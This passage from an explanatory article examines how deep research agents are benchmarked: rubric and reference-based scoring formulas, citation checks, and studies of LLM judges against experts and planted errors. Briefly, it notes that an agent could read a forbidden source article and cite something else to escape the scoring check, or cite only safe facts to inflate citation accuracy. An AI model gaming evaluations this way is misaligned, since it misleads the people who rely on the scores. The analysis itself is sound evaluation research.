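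Comparing two systems on both tests avoids some of this difficulty. OpenAI's deep research agent scored 51.5% on BrowseComp, and a version based on the model o3 scored 52.1% on *DRACO*. Opus 4.6 led by 32 points on BrowseComp and by about 8 on *DRACO*'s reports. The scales differ, the versions and settings may not match, and two systems are far too few to establish a correlation. Still, these scores are no evidence that a big lead in search brings an equally big lead in reports.

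Zhong and colleagues also tested Perplexity's deep research product with Opus 4.6 as its base model, and it scored 70.5%. Perplexity built both the product and the benchmark, so it had an interest in this result. If the figures are right, the system around the model raised its reports' score by almost 11 points, and a buyer could not have predicted that gain from the model's BrowseComp score alone.

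## How benchmarks score whole reports

Benchmarks for reports use three main scoring methods. A judge can compare the report with a reference report, mark it against a rubric, or open the cited sources to see whether they support its claims. DeepResearch Bench, a 100-task benchmark from Du and colleagues, compares reports with a reference in a test called RACE and checks their citations in a test called FACT.

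### Comparison with a reference report

RACE scores every report on the same four qualities, including comprehensiveness, depth and readability, but their weights depend on the task. The judge reads the request and proposes weights several times, and a program averages them. The judge then writes criteria under each quality and weights those as well. For the airport question, one criterion under depth might be whether the report separates the airport's effects from general growth in the region. Finally, the judge reads the agent's report alongside a reference report and scores both on every criterion.

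Suppose the four weights for the airport question are 0.30, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15. An agent's report with marks of 8, 7, 8 and 7 has a weighted total of 7.5, and a reference report with marks of 7, 6, 7 and 6 has a total of 6.5. The final score is

$$S_{\text{final}} = \frac{S_{\text{target}}}{S_{\text{target}} + S_{\text{reference}}} = \frac{7.5}{7.5 + 6.5} \approx 0.536.$$

A weaker report with a total of 6.0 would get 6.0/12.5, or 0.480. The better report's total is 25% higher, yet the final scores differ by less than 0.06. If marks run from 0 to 10, even a perfect report would get only 0.606 against this reference. The formula keeps reports on the same task in the same order but makes large differences look small. Dividing a score by one minus itself recovers the ratio of the report's total to the reference's.

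In the first results, Google's agent scored 48.88, OpenAI's 46.98, Perplexity's 42.25 and Grok's 40.24. Grok's score implies a total of roughly two-thirds of the reference's, which puts it further behind Google's than the scores make it appear. Du and colleagues therefore advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences.

Google's score was close to 50 partly because its own product wrote the reference reports in April 2025. The judge that wrote the criteria and scored the reports was also a Gemini model. Sharma and colleagues object that such designs risk being circular, since models define a good report, supply the example and do the scoring.

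Du and colleagues answer that people chose the four qualities and experts wrote the tasks, so the models worked within limits that humans had set. They also point out that the judge's preferences between pairs of reports matched those of human experts 71% of the time, slightly more often than the experts matched one another. This agreement supports the rankings, but it won't reveal an important omission from the model-written criteria if the raters don't think of it either.

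In May 2026, with Google about to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro, Du and colleagues replaced it with GPT-5.5 as the official judge. The reference reports still come from Gemini. Scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

RACE can also miss false statements because the judge doesn't open the sources. The researchers even strip citation formatting from the reports before judging, since long citations can disturb the marking. An invented job estimate in a well-written airport report would lose marks only if the judge happened to recognise it as wrong.

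### Adding up a rubric

Sharma and colleagues had people write every criterion in ResearchRubrics. One person drafted a request and its rubric, a second reviewed them until both people were satisfied, and a third made a final check. The project produced 101 requests with 2,593 criteria and took more than 2,800 hours. The writers had strong scientific or technical backgrounds and worked on subjects they knew, though not necessarily as specialists.

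The judge gives each criterion a mark $m_i$ of 1 if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. With $w_i$ for the weight of each criterion, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}.$$

Penalties have negative weights, so they lower the top of the fraction but don't count in the bottom.

An airport rubric might have four criteria: a sourced estimate of jobs (+5), a comparison with another airport (+3), a case where the benefits failed to appear (+4), and a penalty for treating passenger growth as proof of regional growth (−2). Suppose a report satisfies the first two, leaves out the contrary case and incurs the penalty. Its score is

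$$\frac{5 + 3 - 2}{5 + 3 + 4} = \frac{6}{12} = 0.50.$$

A benchmark could instead award points for each penalty that a report avoids and divide by the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs. The same report would then score

$$\frac{5 + 3}{5 + 3 + 4 + 2} = \frac{8}{14} \approx 0.57.$$

The second rule would give even a blank page 2/14, or 0.14, because it contains no mistakes, whereas the first rule would give it zero. A benchmark without penalties would give the airport report 8/12, or 0.67. The airport report's scores differ by up to 17 points although the judge's findings are the same, so comparing percentages from different rubric benchmarks is of little use.

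The total also doesn't show which criteria a report failed. ResearchRubrics treats criteria weighted 4 or 5 as mandatory and considers a report fundamentally flawed if it fails one. The airport report lacks its mandatory contrary case but still scores 0.50. A report that met every mandatory criterion could get the same score after enough smaller penalties. Sharma and colleagues warn that a 60% score might reflect dangerous gaps or just a lack of polish.

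In the first tests, in 2025, Google's agent scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Without partial credit, Google's score fell to 61.5%. Longer reports from Google's and OpenAI's agents tended to score somewhat higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28. Sharma and colleagues note that an experiment would need to vary length while keeping the information fixed to separate the effect of useful detail from that of length alone.

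### Putting the answer in the criterion

A human-written rubric can still let false statements through. If a criterion requires only an estimate of jobs, any figure would satisfy it unless the judge knows the right one. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes the expected content in each criterion. One criterion requires a report to attribute labour loss in small cities to a mismatch in the structure of jobs. Any plausible explanation would satisfy a criterion that required only "reasons for labor loss".

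They took this content from 132 review articles and institutional reports by experts, all published under open licences. The construction had four stages:

1. A language model read each article and produced a research request with a set of yes-or-no criteria.
2. A judge applied the criteria to the article itself. If the article passed fewer than 90% of those on information or analysis, the model started again.
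3. Human annotators removed redundant or illogical criteria and clarified the wording.
4. Subject experts spent more than 400 hours checking and revising what remained.

The finished benchmark has 9,430 criteria, about 71 per task, which cover information recall, analysis and presentation. Every criterion counts equally, and a report's score is the share of criteria it passes.

The best systems met fewer than half of the criteria in the first round of tests, in late 2025. OpenAI's agent, running on o3, scored 45.40%, and Google's, running on Gemini 3 Pro, scored 44.60%. OpenAI's agent passed 89% of the presentation criteria but only 50% of the analysis criteria and 40% of the information criteria, so a reader who judged its reports by their presentation would greatly overrate them.

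Li, Du and colleagues interpret the results as a large gap between agents and human experts, but the source article passes nearly all the criteria because they came from it. Another expert who wrote about the same question without seeing the article might fail many of them. For example, one agent's report on portfolio management lost credit for leaving out constant proportion portfolio insurance, a strategy for protecting a minimum value. Some competent reviewers would probably have left it out too.

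The article is also on the web, where an agent could find it and copy the findings. The researchers couldn't block the page inside commercial products, so they told each agent not to use it. The scoring software for *DeepResearch Bench II* scores a criterion −1 when the evidence for it comes from the forbidden article. This catches an agent that cites the article but not one that reads it and cites something else.

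The benchmark's defense against the charge of circularity is that, although a model drafted the criteria, the facts came from an expert's article and experts reviewed the wording. The draft may still have influenced the reviewers, a problem Sharma and colleagues call anchoring. They raise it against LiveResearchBench, where people also reviewed criteria that a model had written. A reviewer checking 70 criteria can easily spot a false one but may not notice that one is missing. The 90% test doesn't catch omissions either, since it only confirms that the article contains what the model extracted.

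Sharma and colleagues also had a model expand and reword their human-written criteria. On Google's reports, agreement between the judge and human annotators fell from 0.76 to 0.56, where 1 would be perfect. The longer wording apparently changed what the criteria meant. This is evidence against letting a model embellish a finished rubric, but it doesn't show how well a model would draft one from a good source.

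### One article or thirty

In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a score depends on the choice of expert report. They collected 3,079 Chinese financial research reports from 64 institutions and sorted them into 99 types, with about 30 reports in a typical type. They then used language models to identify the questions each type of report tends to answer. For oil and gas producers, one question is which verifiable strengths set a company apart from its competitors and whether those strengths can last. To get full credit, an agent has to name competitors and compare like with like. A comparison with an industry average doesn't count.

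In the median type, an expert report covered 54% of the questions on average. The researchers then rescored ten agents on only the questions that one expert report had covered for each task, and average scores rose by 10.5 points. The correlation between the old and new rankings implies that about nine of the 45 pairs of agents switched order, compared with about four when the researchers chose the same number of questions at random. With ten expert reports per type, coverage reached 96% and the ranking barely changed.

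These expert reports discuss different companies, which may explain part of the 54%. Even so, the finding makes a score of 45% against one article look less bad. It also suggests that a benchmark with one source per task partly measures whether an agent happens to cover the same things as that source.

Pooling reports has its own bias, because it turns common practice into the standard. If most analysts neglect a risk, the pooled questions may omit it too. RubricAtlas records which reports support each question, so an outsider can trace a requirement back to human work. Its main score measures only whether an analysis is present. The researchers tried to score the soundness of the arguments separately, but left those results out of the total because two judges agreed poorly on individual flaws.

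### Criteria from Wikipedia and from users

At the opposite extreme from ResearchRubrics, *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses only criteria written by a model. The researchers started from 48 Wikipedia articles and followed links up to three steps away, using Claude Opus 4.8 to choose which links to keep. The model then wrote 144 research requests and 44,102 criteria, about 306 per request. To meet each criterion, a report must cover the relationship between two linked subjects.

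The links form a tree, which makes it possible to score breadth and depth separately. Breadth measures how evenly a report covers the main branches, and depth measures how far it follows chains of related facts. For each task, the overall score is

$$S = \sqrt{B \times D},$$

where $B$ is breadth and $D$ is depth. A report with 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other gets 0.40, while a report with 0.5 for both gets 0.50. Unlike an ordinary average, this formula penalises a report that is strong on one measure and weak on the other.

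The researchers tie every criterion to text from Wikipedia, so Claude can't simply make up what a report should contain. They also use a different company's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the judge. But Claude decides which links are relevant, and the agents never see its choices. A concise report that picks the five points most useful to a client would score poorly against 306 criteria, even if the client preferred it.

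*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) began with requests from hired crowd workers, covering everyday and professional needs such as company research, policy data and technical tools. Experts turned these into 203 tasks and wrote 4,014 criteria. The project took more than 4,500 hours. About 40% of the criteria specify a number, an event or a named document, which gives the judge something definite to look for. Each criterion has a weight between 0 and 1, so an extra false statement lowers the score only if it causes the report to fail a criterion.

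Perplexity's DRACO benchmark draws on real requests to the company's own research product. Zhong and colleagues rewrote the requests to protect users' privacy and made them harder. According to a summary from Harvard, each task has an average of 39 criteria, covering factual accuracy, breadth and depth of analysis, presentation and citation quality. Agents were again strong on presentation and had the most room for improvement on factual accuracy. Experts wrote the rubrics, which largely avoids the circularity of model-written criteria, but the tasks still favour the kinds of requests people already bring to Perplexity.

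### Checking claims against their sources

FACT starts from the agent's report instead of a list of expected content. A model extracts each statement with a citation and pairs it with the cited page's URL. If several statements make the same point and cite the same page, the model keeps only one. A program then fetches the text of each page, and a judge decides whether the text supports the statement.

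Two measures are useful here. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to, and citation recall is the share of claims that their citations support. Suppose an airport report makes 40 factual claims, 30 of them with one citation each, and 24 of those citations hold up. Then

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{24}{30} = 0.80, \qquad \text{citation recall} = \frac{24}{40} = 0.60.$$

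If the agent deleted the six bad citations but kept the claims, precision would rise to 1.00 and recall would stay at 0.60. The reader would learn nothing more about the 16 unsupported claims.

FACT measures citation precision (under the name "citation accuracy"). Instead of recall, it uses "effective citations", the average number of supported statements per report. It excludes uncited claims, so an agent can score high on citation accuracy by citing only a few safe facts.

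| Agent (2025) | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90.24% | 31.26 |
| Grok | 83.59% | 8.15 |
| Google | 81.44% | 111.21 |
| OpenAI | 77.96% | 40.79 |

These figures from Du and colleagues imply that a typical Google report had about 25 citations that failed the check, compared with three or four in a Perplexity report, but Google's reports contained more than three times as many supported statements. Which agent's report is better depends on whether the reader plans to check the citations.

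The circularity objection is weaker for FACT because it checks statements against the pages the report cites. Models still extract the statements and judge whether the pages support them, and the agent still chooses which pages to cite. Li, Du and colleagues point out that a false claim can pass if it comes from an unreliable site. FACT also can't detect when a report leaves out a relevant study.

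Other benchmarks try to cover more. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) assesses citation accuracy and whether a reader can trace claims to their sources, and it scores consistency and depth of analysis separately. *DEER*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, combines expert-designed criteria with claim checking across the whole report. This broader checking addresses the problem of uncited claims but takes more resources.

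### Scores in autumn 2026

*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat team, 2026) compares four systems on the three older benchmarks. In the team's own system, several planners agree on an outline, separate research agents handle the sections, and editors reconcile the drafts. The other three are commercial products that run on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| System | DeepResearch Bench (RACE) | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
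|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat | 55.25 | 51.35 | 79.83 |
| ChatGPT | 54.95 | 47.16 | 74.21 |
| Claude | 53.43 | 48.18 | 72.91 |
| Gemini | 50.21 | 46.72 | 64.92 |

LongCat leads on all three, but its 0.30-point lead on RACE is too small to mean much, and the team says the results don't establish statistical significance. Reversing the RACE formula implies that LongCat's reports score about 23% higher than the April 2025 references, while Gemini's score about the same as the references. On DeepResearch Bench II, the three commercial products still meet fewer than half the criteria. The scores are only slightly higher than those from late 2025, though the comparison is rough because the judge changed.

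The LongCat team ran these tests itself, and trained its models partly on research tasks that resemble the benchmarks. Some of those tasks start from a review article and pair a request with a rubric, much as DeepResearch Bench II does. LongCat may therefore have an advantage on reports of this kind that would not carry over to other requests. The team published no FACT results. It notes that the count of effective citations grows with report length.

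Much of LongCat's score on DeepResearch Bench II comes from how the system organises the work. Replacing a simple search-and-write loop with the full system, while keeping the earlier model, raised the score from 33.13 to 48.68. Switching to the newer model added less than three points.

Other teams have reported higher scores than LongCat's on the same benchmarks. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that their system, DuMate-DeepResearch, scored 58.03 on DeepResearch Bench and 61.95 on its successor, DeepResearch Bench II. NVIDIA's AI-Q scored 55.95 and 54.50, according to Machine Heart's *What Does DeepResearch Bench Measure?*. Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard lists a top score of 56.1% on a slightly smaller set of 130 tasks. These runs may have used different judges, so the scores can't be combined with LongCat's in a single ranking.

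On RubricAtlas, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 59.5 from one judge and 50.6 from another. Its lead over second-placed GLM-5.3 was two points or less with either judge, which is within the margin of error.

The other two new benchmarks rank the leading models differently. GPT-5.6 Sol came first on LifeSearch with 63.4%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 56.1%. On DRBench Pro, Claude Opus 5 came first with 57.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.8%. The benchmarks differ in both test conditions and criteria. LifeSearch gave every model the same search tools, and it often requires one exact figure or document. DRBench Pro let these two models use their own providers' search, and it rewards a report for covering hundreds of connected facts. A company choosing between the two models would learn more from the benchmark whose criteria best match its own requests than from either ranking alone.

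## Testing the judges against experts and planted errors

Report benchmarks get almost all their published scores from judges, so the scores can be no more trustworthy than the judges. Researchers have tested several judges against human experts and with planted errors.

### Five experts and six systems

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) studied the judge in ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI that uses real users' questions about computer science. Each report's score is the average of four marks given by the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash: the share of expected points the report covers, the share of its paragraphs that are relevant, its citation precision and its citation recall.

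The researchers hired five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, to read reports from six systems. For each of 200 questions, an expert read three reports and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals by their own standards, with ties allowed. This took 45 to 50 minutes per question. Ranking three reports gives three pairwise comparisons, so the study had 600 in total, and two experts made each one.

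The two experts reached the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, and the judge agreed with the experts on 51.6%. Each pair has three possible verdicts, including a tie, so random picks would match a third of the time. When the experts agreed with each other, the judge matched them 62.4% of the time.

Hwang and colleagues also compared rankings using a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties. Without ties, the formula is

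$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The judge's correlation with the experts was 0.40 for the six systems' average scores but only 0.25 for single reports. Leaving ties aside, these figures mean that the judge and the experts ordered about 70% of pairs of systems the same way, and about 62% of pairs of reports.

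Much of the disagreement was over one product, Elicit, whose reports the judge rated higher than the experts did. Without Elicit, the correlation for systems rises from 0.40 to 0.70. The researchers had converted all the reports to a common format, and they suspect that this made Elicit's reports less appealing to readers. If so, 0.40 understates how well the judge ranks systems. But a benchmark's designers can't normally know which product their judge will misjudge, so 0.70 may be too high.

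Changing the judge model made little difference. The researchers repeated the scoring with other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and agreement with the experts stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%.

### How ties change the figures

In the 55.0% figure, cases where one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner count as disagreements, even though those experts are closer to agreement than two who pick opposite winners. Hwang and colleagues report that giving such cases half credit raises agreement between experts to 82.9%.

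Half credit can't produce the published figure, however. The experts disagreed on 45% of pairs, so half credit could add at most 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. Full credit would produce the published figure if one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner on 27.9% of pairs. The experts would then have picked opposite winners on only 17.1% of pairs, and most of their disagreements would have been about whether a difference was large enough to matter.

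How often the judge agrees with the experts also depends on how ties are handled. Two averages of four marks are rarely equal, so the researchers had to choose how close two scores must be to count as a tie. A benchmark without ties avoids this choice, but random picks would then match the experts half the time instead of a third of the time.

Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. ResearchQA, another benchmark of research questions, reports 84% agreement between experts and 75% between the judge and experts, but it compared only three systems. When Hwang and colleagues restricted their data to three systems of clearly different quality, agreement rose substantially. High agreement may therefore mean only that the reports were easy to tell apart.

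### Why experts disagree

In this study, one expert's medals mostly followed that expert's own marks for relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on whether citations supported the claims. No fixed average of the four marks could match both experts' medals.

The judge agreed less with the experts on topics they knew better. Hwang and colleagues had four of the five experts choose existing questions near their own fields, then had all five write new questions on topics they knew very well. The judge matched their preferences on 65.0% of pairs for the chosen questions and 57.3% for the ones they had written. The correlation for single reports fell from 0.50 to 0.25. The researchers conclude that the judge is a better stand-in for a general researcher than for a specialist.

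This conclusion is plausible, but the samples were small (60 pairs in one set and 75 in the other), so a gap of under eight points could easily be due to chance. The change also varied by question. Agreement on which paragraphs were irrelevant rose from 43% to 55%, while agreement on whether citations fully supported the claims fell from 63% to 53%. Specialists may expect more support for a claim because they know how much literature exists.

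Expert disagreement doesn't set an upper limit on a judge's performance. Suppose that one report in each pair really is better and that each expert independently picks it 80% of the time. Two experts will then agree on

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$$

of pairs, while a perfect judge would agree with each expert on 80%. A judge that also agrees with experts 68% of the time is about as good as one expert, provided that its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. It would still pick the worse report in one pair out of five.

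### Giving the judge an expert's notes

*DEER* compared five judge models with human experts. Two specialists independently rated each of 45 reports from 1 to 5, taking about an hour and a half per report. On pairs of reports about the same task, the judges matched the order given by the experts' average ratings 84% of the time, while the two experts matched each other 79% of the time. The comparison favored the judges because an average of two ratings is steadier than a single rating.

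The judges fell short of the experts on a finer measure, the correlation between scores. Their scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.81 between the experts themselves (1 would be perfect). These figures are rough because the researchers calculated each correlation from only three reports and then averaged over 15 tasks.

The judges reached a correlation of 0.73 only when they had notes, written by an expert for each task, listing what a good report should contain. Without the notes, the correlation was 0.64. For a report on when a certain algorithm converges, for example, the notes list a proof that it converges if the rewards are bounded and a case where it fails. The notes supply knowledge that a judge may lack, but someone has to write them for every new request. The correlation also depended on the model. With the notes, it was 0.81 for GPT-5.2 and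 only 0.63 for Claude Opus 4.1.

### Judges that agree with each other

Two judges that agree may share a mistake. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *LitReview Arena*, where they compared judges with experts on literature reviews. They recruited 105 people who had written AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. Each expert read two anonymous drafts side by side and said which was better on five questions. People wrote some of the drafts, and AI systems wrote the others.

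The researchers then put 500 of these comparisons to two judge models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2. The first column below compares Qwen with the experts.

| Question | Judge and experts | Two experts | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 59% | 83% | 78% |
| Support for claims | 55% | 56% | 75% |
| Structure | 60% | 64% | 75% |
| Research suggestions | 62% | 56% | 74% |
| Overall usefulness | 61% | 86% | 75% |

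On overall usefulness, experts agreed with one another 86% of the time, but the judge agreed with them only 61% of the time, so a lack of expert consensus can't explain the judge's lower rate. On support for claims, the judge agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other, but judges agreed with one another more often, 75% of the time. A developer who checked one judge against another would therefore trust both too much.

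Ties lower the scores in the first column somewhat, because the judge always had to choose a winner and got half credit whenever the experts were neutral. Even a judge that matched every expert preference would have scored below 100%.

Experts ranked the human drafts first of ten on overall usefulness, while the judge ranked them eighth. In the experts' comparisons, AI systems won only 23% of their decisive matches against the human drafts. The researchers also rated the drafts on a scale that works like chess ratings. The experts' results imply that a human draft would beat one from GPT-5.2, the best AI system in the test, about 78% of the time, while the judge's results imply that the human draft would almost never win.

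Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the judges' shared preference for fluency and surface polish. Their explanation fits the results, but confirming it would take an experiment that varied the polish while keeping the content fixed.

They also built a corrected judge, LitJudge, which is given similar comparisons that experts have already decided, along with research suggestions from human drafts. Its ranking for overall usefulness had a correlation of 0.79 with the experts' ranking, up from 0.47. The approach also worked on areas of AI that the researchers had held out. But since the judge learns from human drafts, part of the gain may come from recognising what a human draft looks like.

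*DEER* did not find the same pattern. Its five judges' rankings correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, about as closely as they did with the experts' rankings (0.71). All the reports in that test came from AI systems, so it could not have detected a bias against human writing.

### When annotators see the judge's marks first

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) got a far more favourable result in *A Tale of Two Graphs*. They built DualGraph, a research agent that stores what it learns separately from the outline of its report, and evaluated it partly with RACE, which compares reports with a reference. To check the judge, they had five people with research experience review its marks on 254 criteria from ten cases. The reviewers called the judge's mark and reasoning reasonable in 1,238 of 1,270 ratings, or 97.5%. All five did so on 88.6% of the criteria.

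The reviewers saw the judge's mark and explanation first, and only had to say whether both were reasonable. A reviewer who would have given a report 5 out of 10 might accept a 7 that came with a sensible explanation. This matters especially for RACE, because its score depends on the difference between two reports. If reviewers would accept either 7 and 6 or 6 and 7 for the two reports, they could endorse every mark without agreeing on which report is better.

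The Allen Institute study offers some evidence of how much the judge's explanation can sway people. When experts and the judge disagreed about a paragraph's relevance, Hwang and colleagues showed the experts the paragraph again with the judge's reasons. The experts kept their own answers only 15% to 17% of the time. Otherwise they switched to the judge's answer or accepted it as a matter of opinion. Some may have noticed a real mistake of their own, but because they saw the judge's reasons before reconsidering, the study can't separate persuasion from independent agreement.

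The 97.5% figure shows that the judge rarely wrote something a careful reader would consider absurd. A stronger check would be to secretly change some of the marks and count how many changes the reviewers caught.

### Planting one error

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested the judges with planted errors. They took reports and traces from research agents and had a language model insert one fault at a chosen place, leaving everything else unchanged. For example, the model might remove the evidence for a job estimate in a report on small airports but keep the estimate. Two annotators confirmed that the altered version had the intended fault, that the original didn't, and that the edit had introduced no other major problem.

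This design avoids much of the trouble with expert opinion. The original may have weaknesses, but the altered version has the same ones plus the planted error, so nobody has to weigh citations against structure to tell which is better.

The benchmark, REFLECT, has 140 pairs with a fault in the agent's reasoning, 132 with a fault in its use of tools, and 200 with a fault in the final report. In the main test, a judge scored the two versions in each pair separately and passed only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The table shows six of the 14 judges.

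| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

The best results were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. No judge was best at all three. Claude Opus 4.7 did well on tool use and poorly on reasoning, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, did the reverse. The researchers tested these models in the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

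### Why 50% is not the chance level

The best score for reports looks worse than a coin toss, but that comparison is misleading because a tie counts as a failure. If a judge gives both versions the same score on a share $t$ of pairs, and otherwise favours each version equally often, its expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1 - t}{2}.$$

A judge that picked whole numbers from 1 to 10 at random would tie on a tenth of pairs and get 45% right. One that picked 80 or 85 at random would tie on half and get 25% right, and one that gave every report an 8 would get none right. Qwen3-32B got all 140 reasoning pairs wrong, which is practically impossible by guessing, so it must have given equal scores to many pairs.

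The 47.5% for reports could therefore come from very different judges. One judge might call a tie on 45% of pairs and prefer the altered version on 7.5%, so it would be right 86% of the time when it saw a difference. Another might never call a tie and be wrong on 52.5% of pairs. Only the first judge's preferences would be useful.

On more than half of the pairs, inserting a fault into a report did not lower its score. A tie doesn't prove that the judge missed the fault. It may have detected one bad sentence in a long report and still given the report an 8. A coarse overall score leaves little room to record a small fault, even one in the sentence the reader intends to act on. Whether the judge missed the fault or detected it without lowering the score matters less to someone who relies on the score alone.

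### Shorter passages and direct comparison

Judges did better when they scored one passage or step at a time. With a rubric, GPT-5.4's accuracy on reports rose from 38.0% to 55.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 32.5% to 56.9%. Their accuracy on reasoning also rose to about 55%. A fault that barely affects the quality of a whole report can ruin a paragraph, so the judge has more reason to lower the score.

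The rubric also mattered. Without one, scoring by passage raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on reports by less than three points, to 34.8%. The researchers knew which passage they had altered, but a user wouldn't know where the faults were, so a judge would have to score every passage. That would cost more and give the judge more chances to object to a sound passage. Wang, He and colleagues also found that judges noticed some faults better when they saw the whole text. For instance, a report may drift away from the question even though no single paragraph looks wrong.

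The most accurate settings, in which a judge saw both versions together and reasoned before choosing, were among the more expensive. The researchers also swapped the order of the versions to reduce any preference for the first or second. Part of the advantage comes from the test itself, because showing two versions that differ in one passage draws attention to that passage. Someone who receives a single report from an agent has no error-free version to compare it with.

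When a judge had to score the original above four to seven faulty versions, accuracy fell, especially for traces. A developer who generates several reports and keeps the highest-scoring one faces a similar problem, because each extra report is another chance for the judge to overrate a faulty one.

### Choosing among complete reports

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested direct comparison on reports that different systems wrote independently. It has 160 pairs, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four. The reports in each group answer the same request and have similar lengths.

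Judges were much more accurate when they compared reports directly than when they scored them one at a time, by an average of 24.8 points for pairs and 28.4 for sets of four. One version of Qwen3-235B got 81% of pairs right by direct comparison but only 52.5% with separate scores. The separate scores tended to cluster at 80 and 85, so reports of different quality often tied. A judge that sees both reports doesn't have to apply a numerical scale consistently from one report to the next.

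However, the order in which the judge saw the reports could change its accuracy by up to seven points. Direct comparison also shows only which of two reports is better, and that report may still be unfit to use.

Ranking four reports was much harder than choosing between two. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 82% of pairs right but put only 31% of sets of four in the correct order. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 92% and 33%.

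Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. Four reports form six pairs, and all six must come out right. If the six verdicts were independent and each had an 82% chance of being right, the chance of a perfect ranking would be

$$0.82^6 \approx 0.30,$$

which is close to Gemini's result. The same calculation gives about 60% for GPT-4.1, so its fall to 33% suggests a real difficulty with longer inputs or finer distinctions. With only 33 sets of four, though, each set is worth three percentage points, so these results are imprecise.

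The bigger problem is that the correct answers came from other judge models. Liu and colleagues took their reports from two existing benchmarks and used those benchmarks' own judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, to decide which reports were better. Annotators who had or were studying for PhDs then removed the cases where they completely disagreed with those verdicts, but milder disagreements could stay in. A judge can therefore be marked wrong for disagreeing with another judge, even where a panel of experts might have agreed with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average result, and its close relationship to Gemini 2.5 Pro may have helped.

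The judges that supplied the answers had also used detailed rubrics that the judges under test did not see. The researchers examined 52 wrong verdicts by hand and found that the judge had relied on qualities outside the rubric in 63.5% of them. Some of those verdicts were surely poor, but others may reflect defensible differences over what makes a good report, like those between the Allen Institute's experts.

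### Length and polish

The evidence that judges favour long reports is weaker than common warnings suggest. *DEER* found almost no correlation between length and score across 800 reports (−0.02 on one measure and 0.10 on another). The correlation was also close to zero within most of the 50 tasks, so the overall result doesn't come from strong, opposite biases cancelling out. This judge used 130 fixed criteria and an expert's notes, which may have helped it score content rather than length. In ResearchRubrics, however, longer reports from two commercial agents scored somewhat higher.

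*DeepResearch RewardBench* matches its reports on length, so it provides little evidence about how length affects judges. Even so, in about four of the 52 wrong verdicts, the judge mistook length, headings or formatting for substance. In about four others, the judge overlooked missing or invented references, often because precise-looking numbers swayed it. Liu and colleagues describe dense tables as especially misleading.

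Gaps in a judge's knowledge can also make it too harsh. In about four more cases, the judge marked down true statements as invented because it lacked the facts, which may have been too recent for it. This is a serious weakness in grading deep research agents, since people often use them to find out what has changed.

Judges can be lenient about citations even when they have the evidence. Hwang and colleagues had experts and the judge assess the same claims. The experts and the judge agreed 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim and 75% of the time on whether each citation was relevant. When they disagreed, the judge usually gave the more favorable rating.

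### How a judge can rank systems but miss a false claim

Averaging over many reports can rank agents well even when the judge's scores for single reports are unreliable. Suppose agent A's reports deserve 7.5 out of 10 on average and agent B's deserve 7.0, and the judge's scores for single reports vary randomly around those averages with a standard deviation of 1.5. On any one task, A's report will score higher only about 59% of the time. After 100 tasks, A has about a 99% chance of having the higher average.

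The judge's errors in A's favour and B's favour have largely cancelled out, although it is no more accurate on any single report. This helps explain why Hwang and colleagues found a higher correlation for systems than for single reports. A company comparing agents overall can make some use of such a judge, but a client can't rely on it to check whether the job estimate on page four is true.

A judge may rank the agents correctly, as the experts do, without noticing any false claims. It might reward agent A for answering the question more fully, and A's reports might also contain fewer false claims because A's careful reading helps with both.

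Averaging over more comparisons doesn't remove a judge's consistent bias. The judge in *LitReview Arena* ranked human drafts near the bottom across hundreds of comparisons, and more comparisons would only have made that wrong result look more certain. If one agent writes as well as another but invents twice as many figures, a judge that doesn't check figures will rate them about equally, however many reports it reads.

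## How failures differ between finding an answer and writing a report

Yu and colleagues examined traces from both kinds of task to find the steps where runs went wrong. They ran GPT-5-mini and MiroThinker-30B on 403 short-answer tasks from four benchmarks, and two report-writing agents, Open Deep Research and Step-DeepResearch, on the 100 requests in DeepResearch Bench. GPT-5 then classified the errors in the traces, using categories the researchers had drawn up from a sample of traces.

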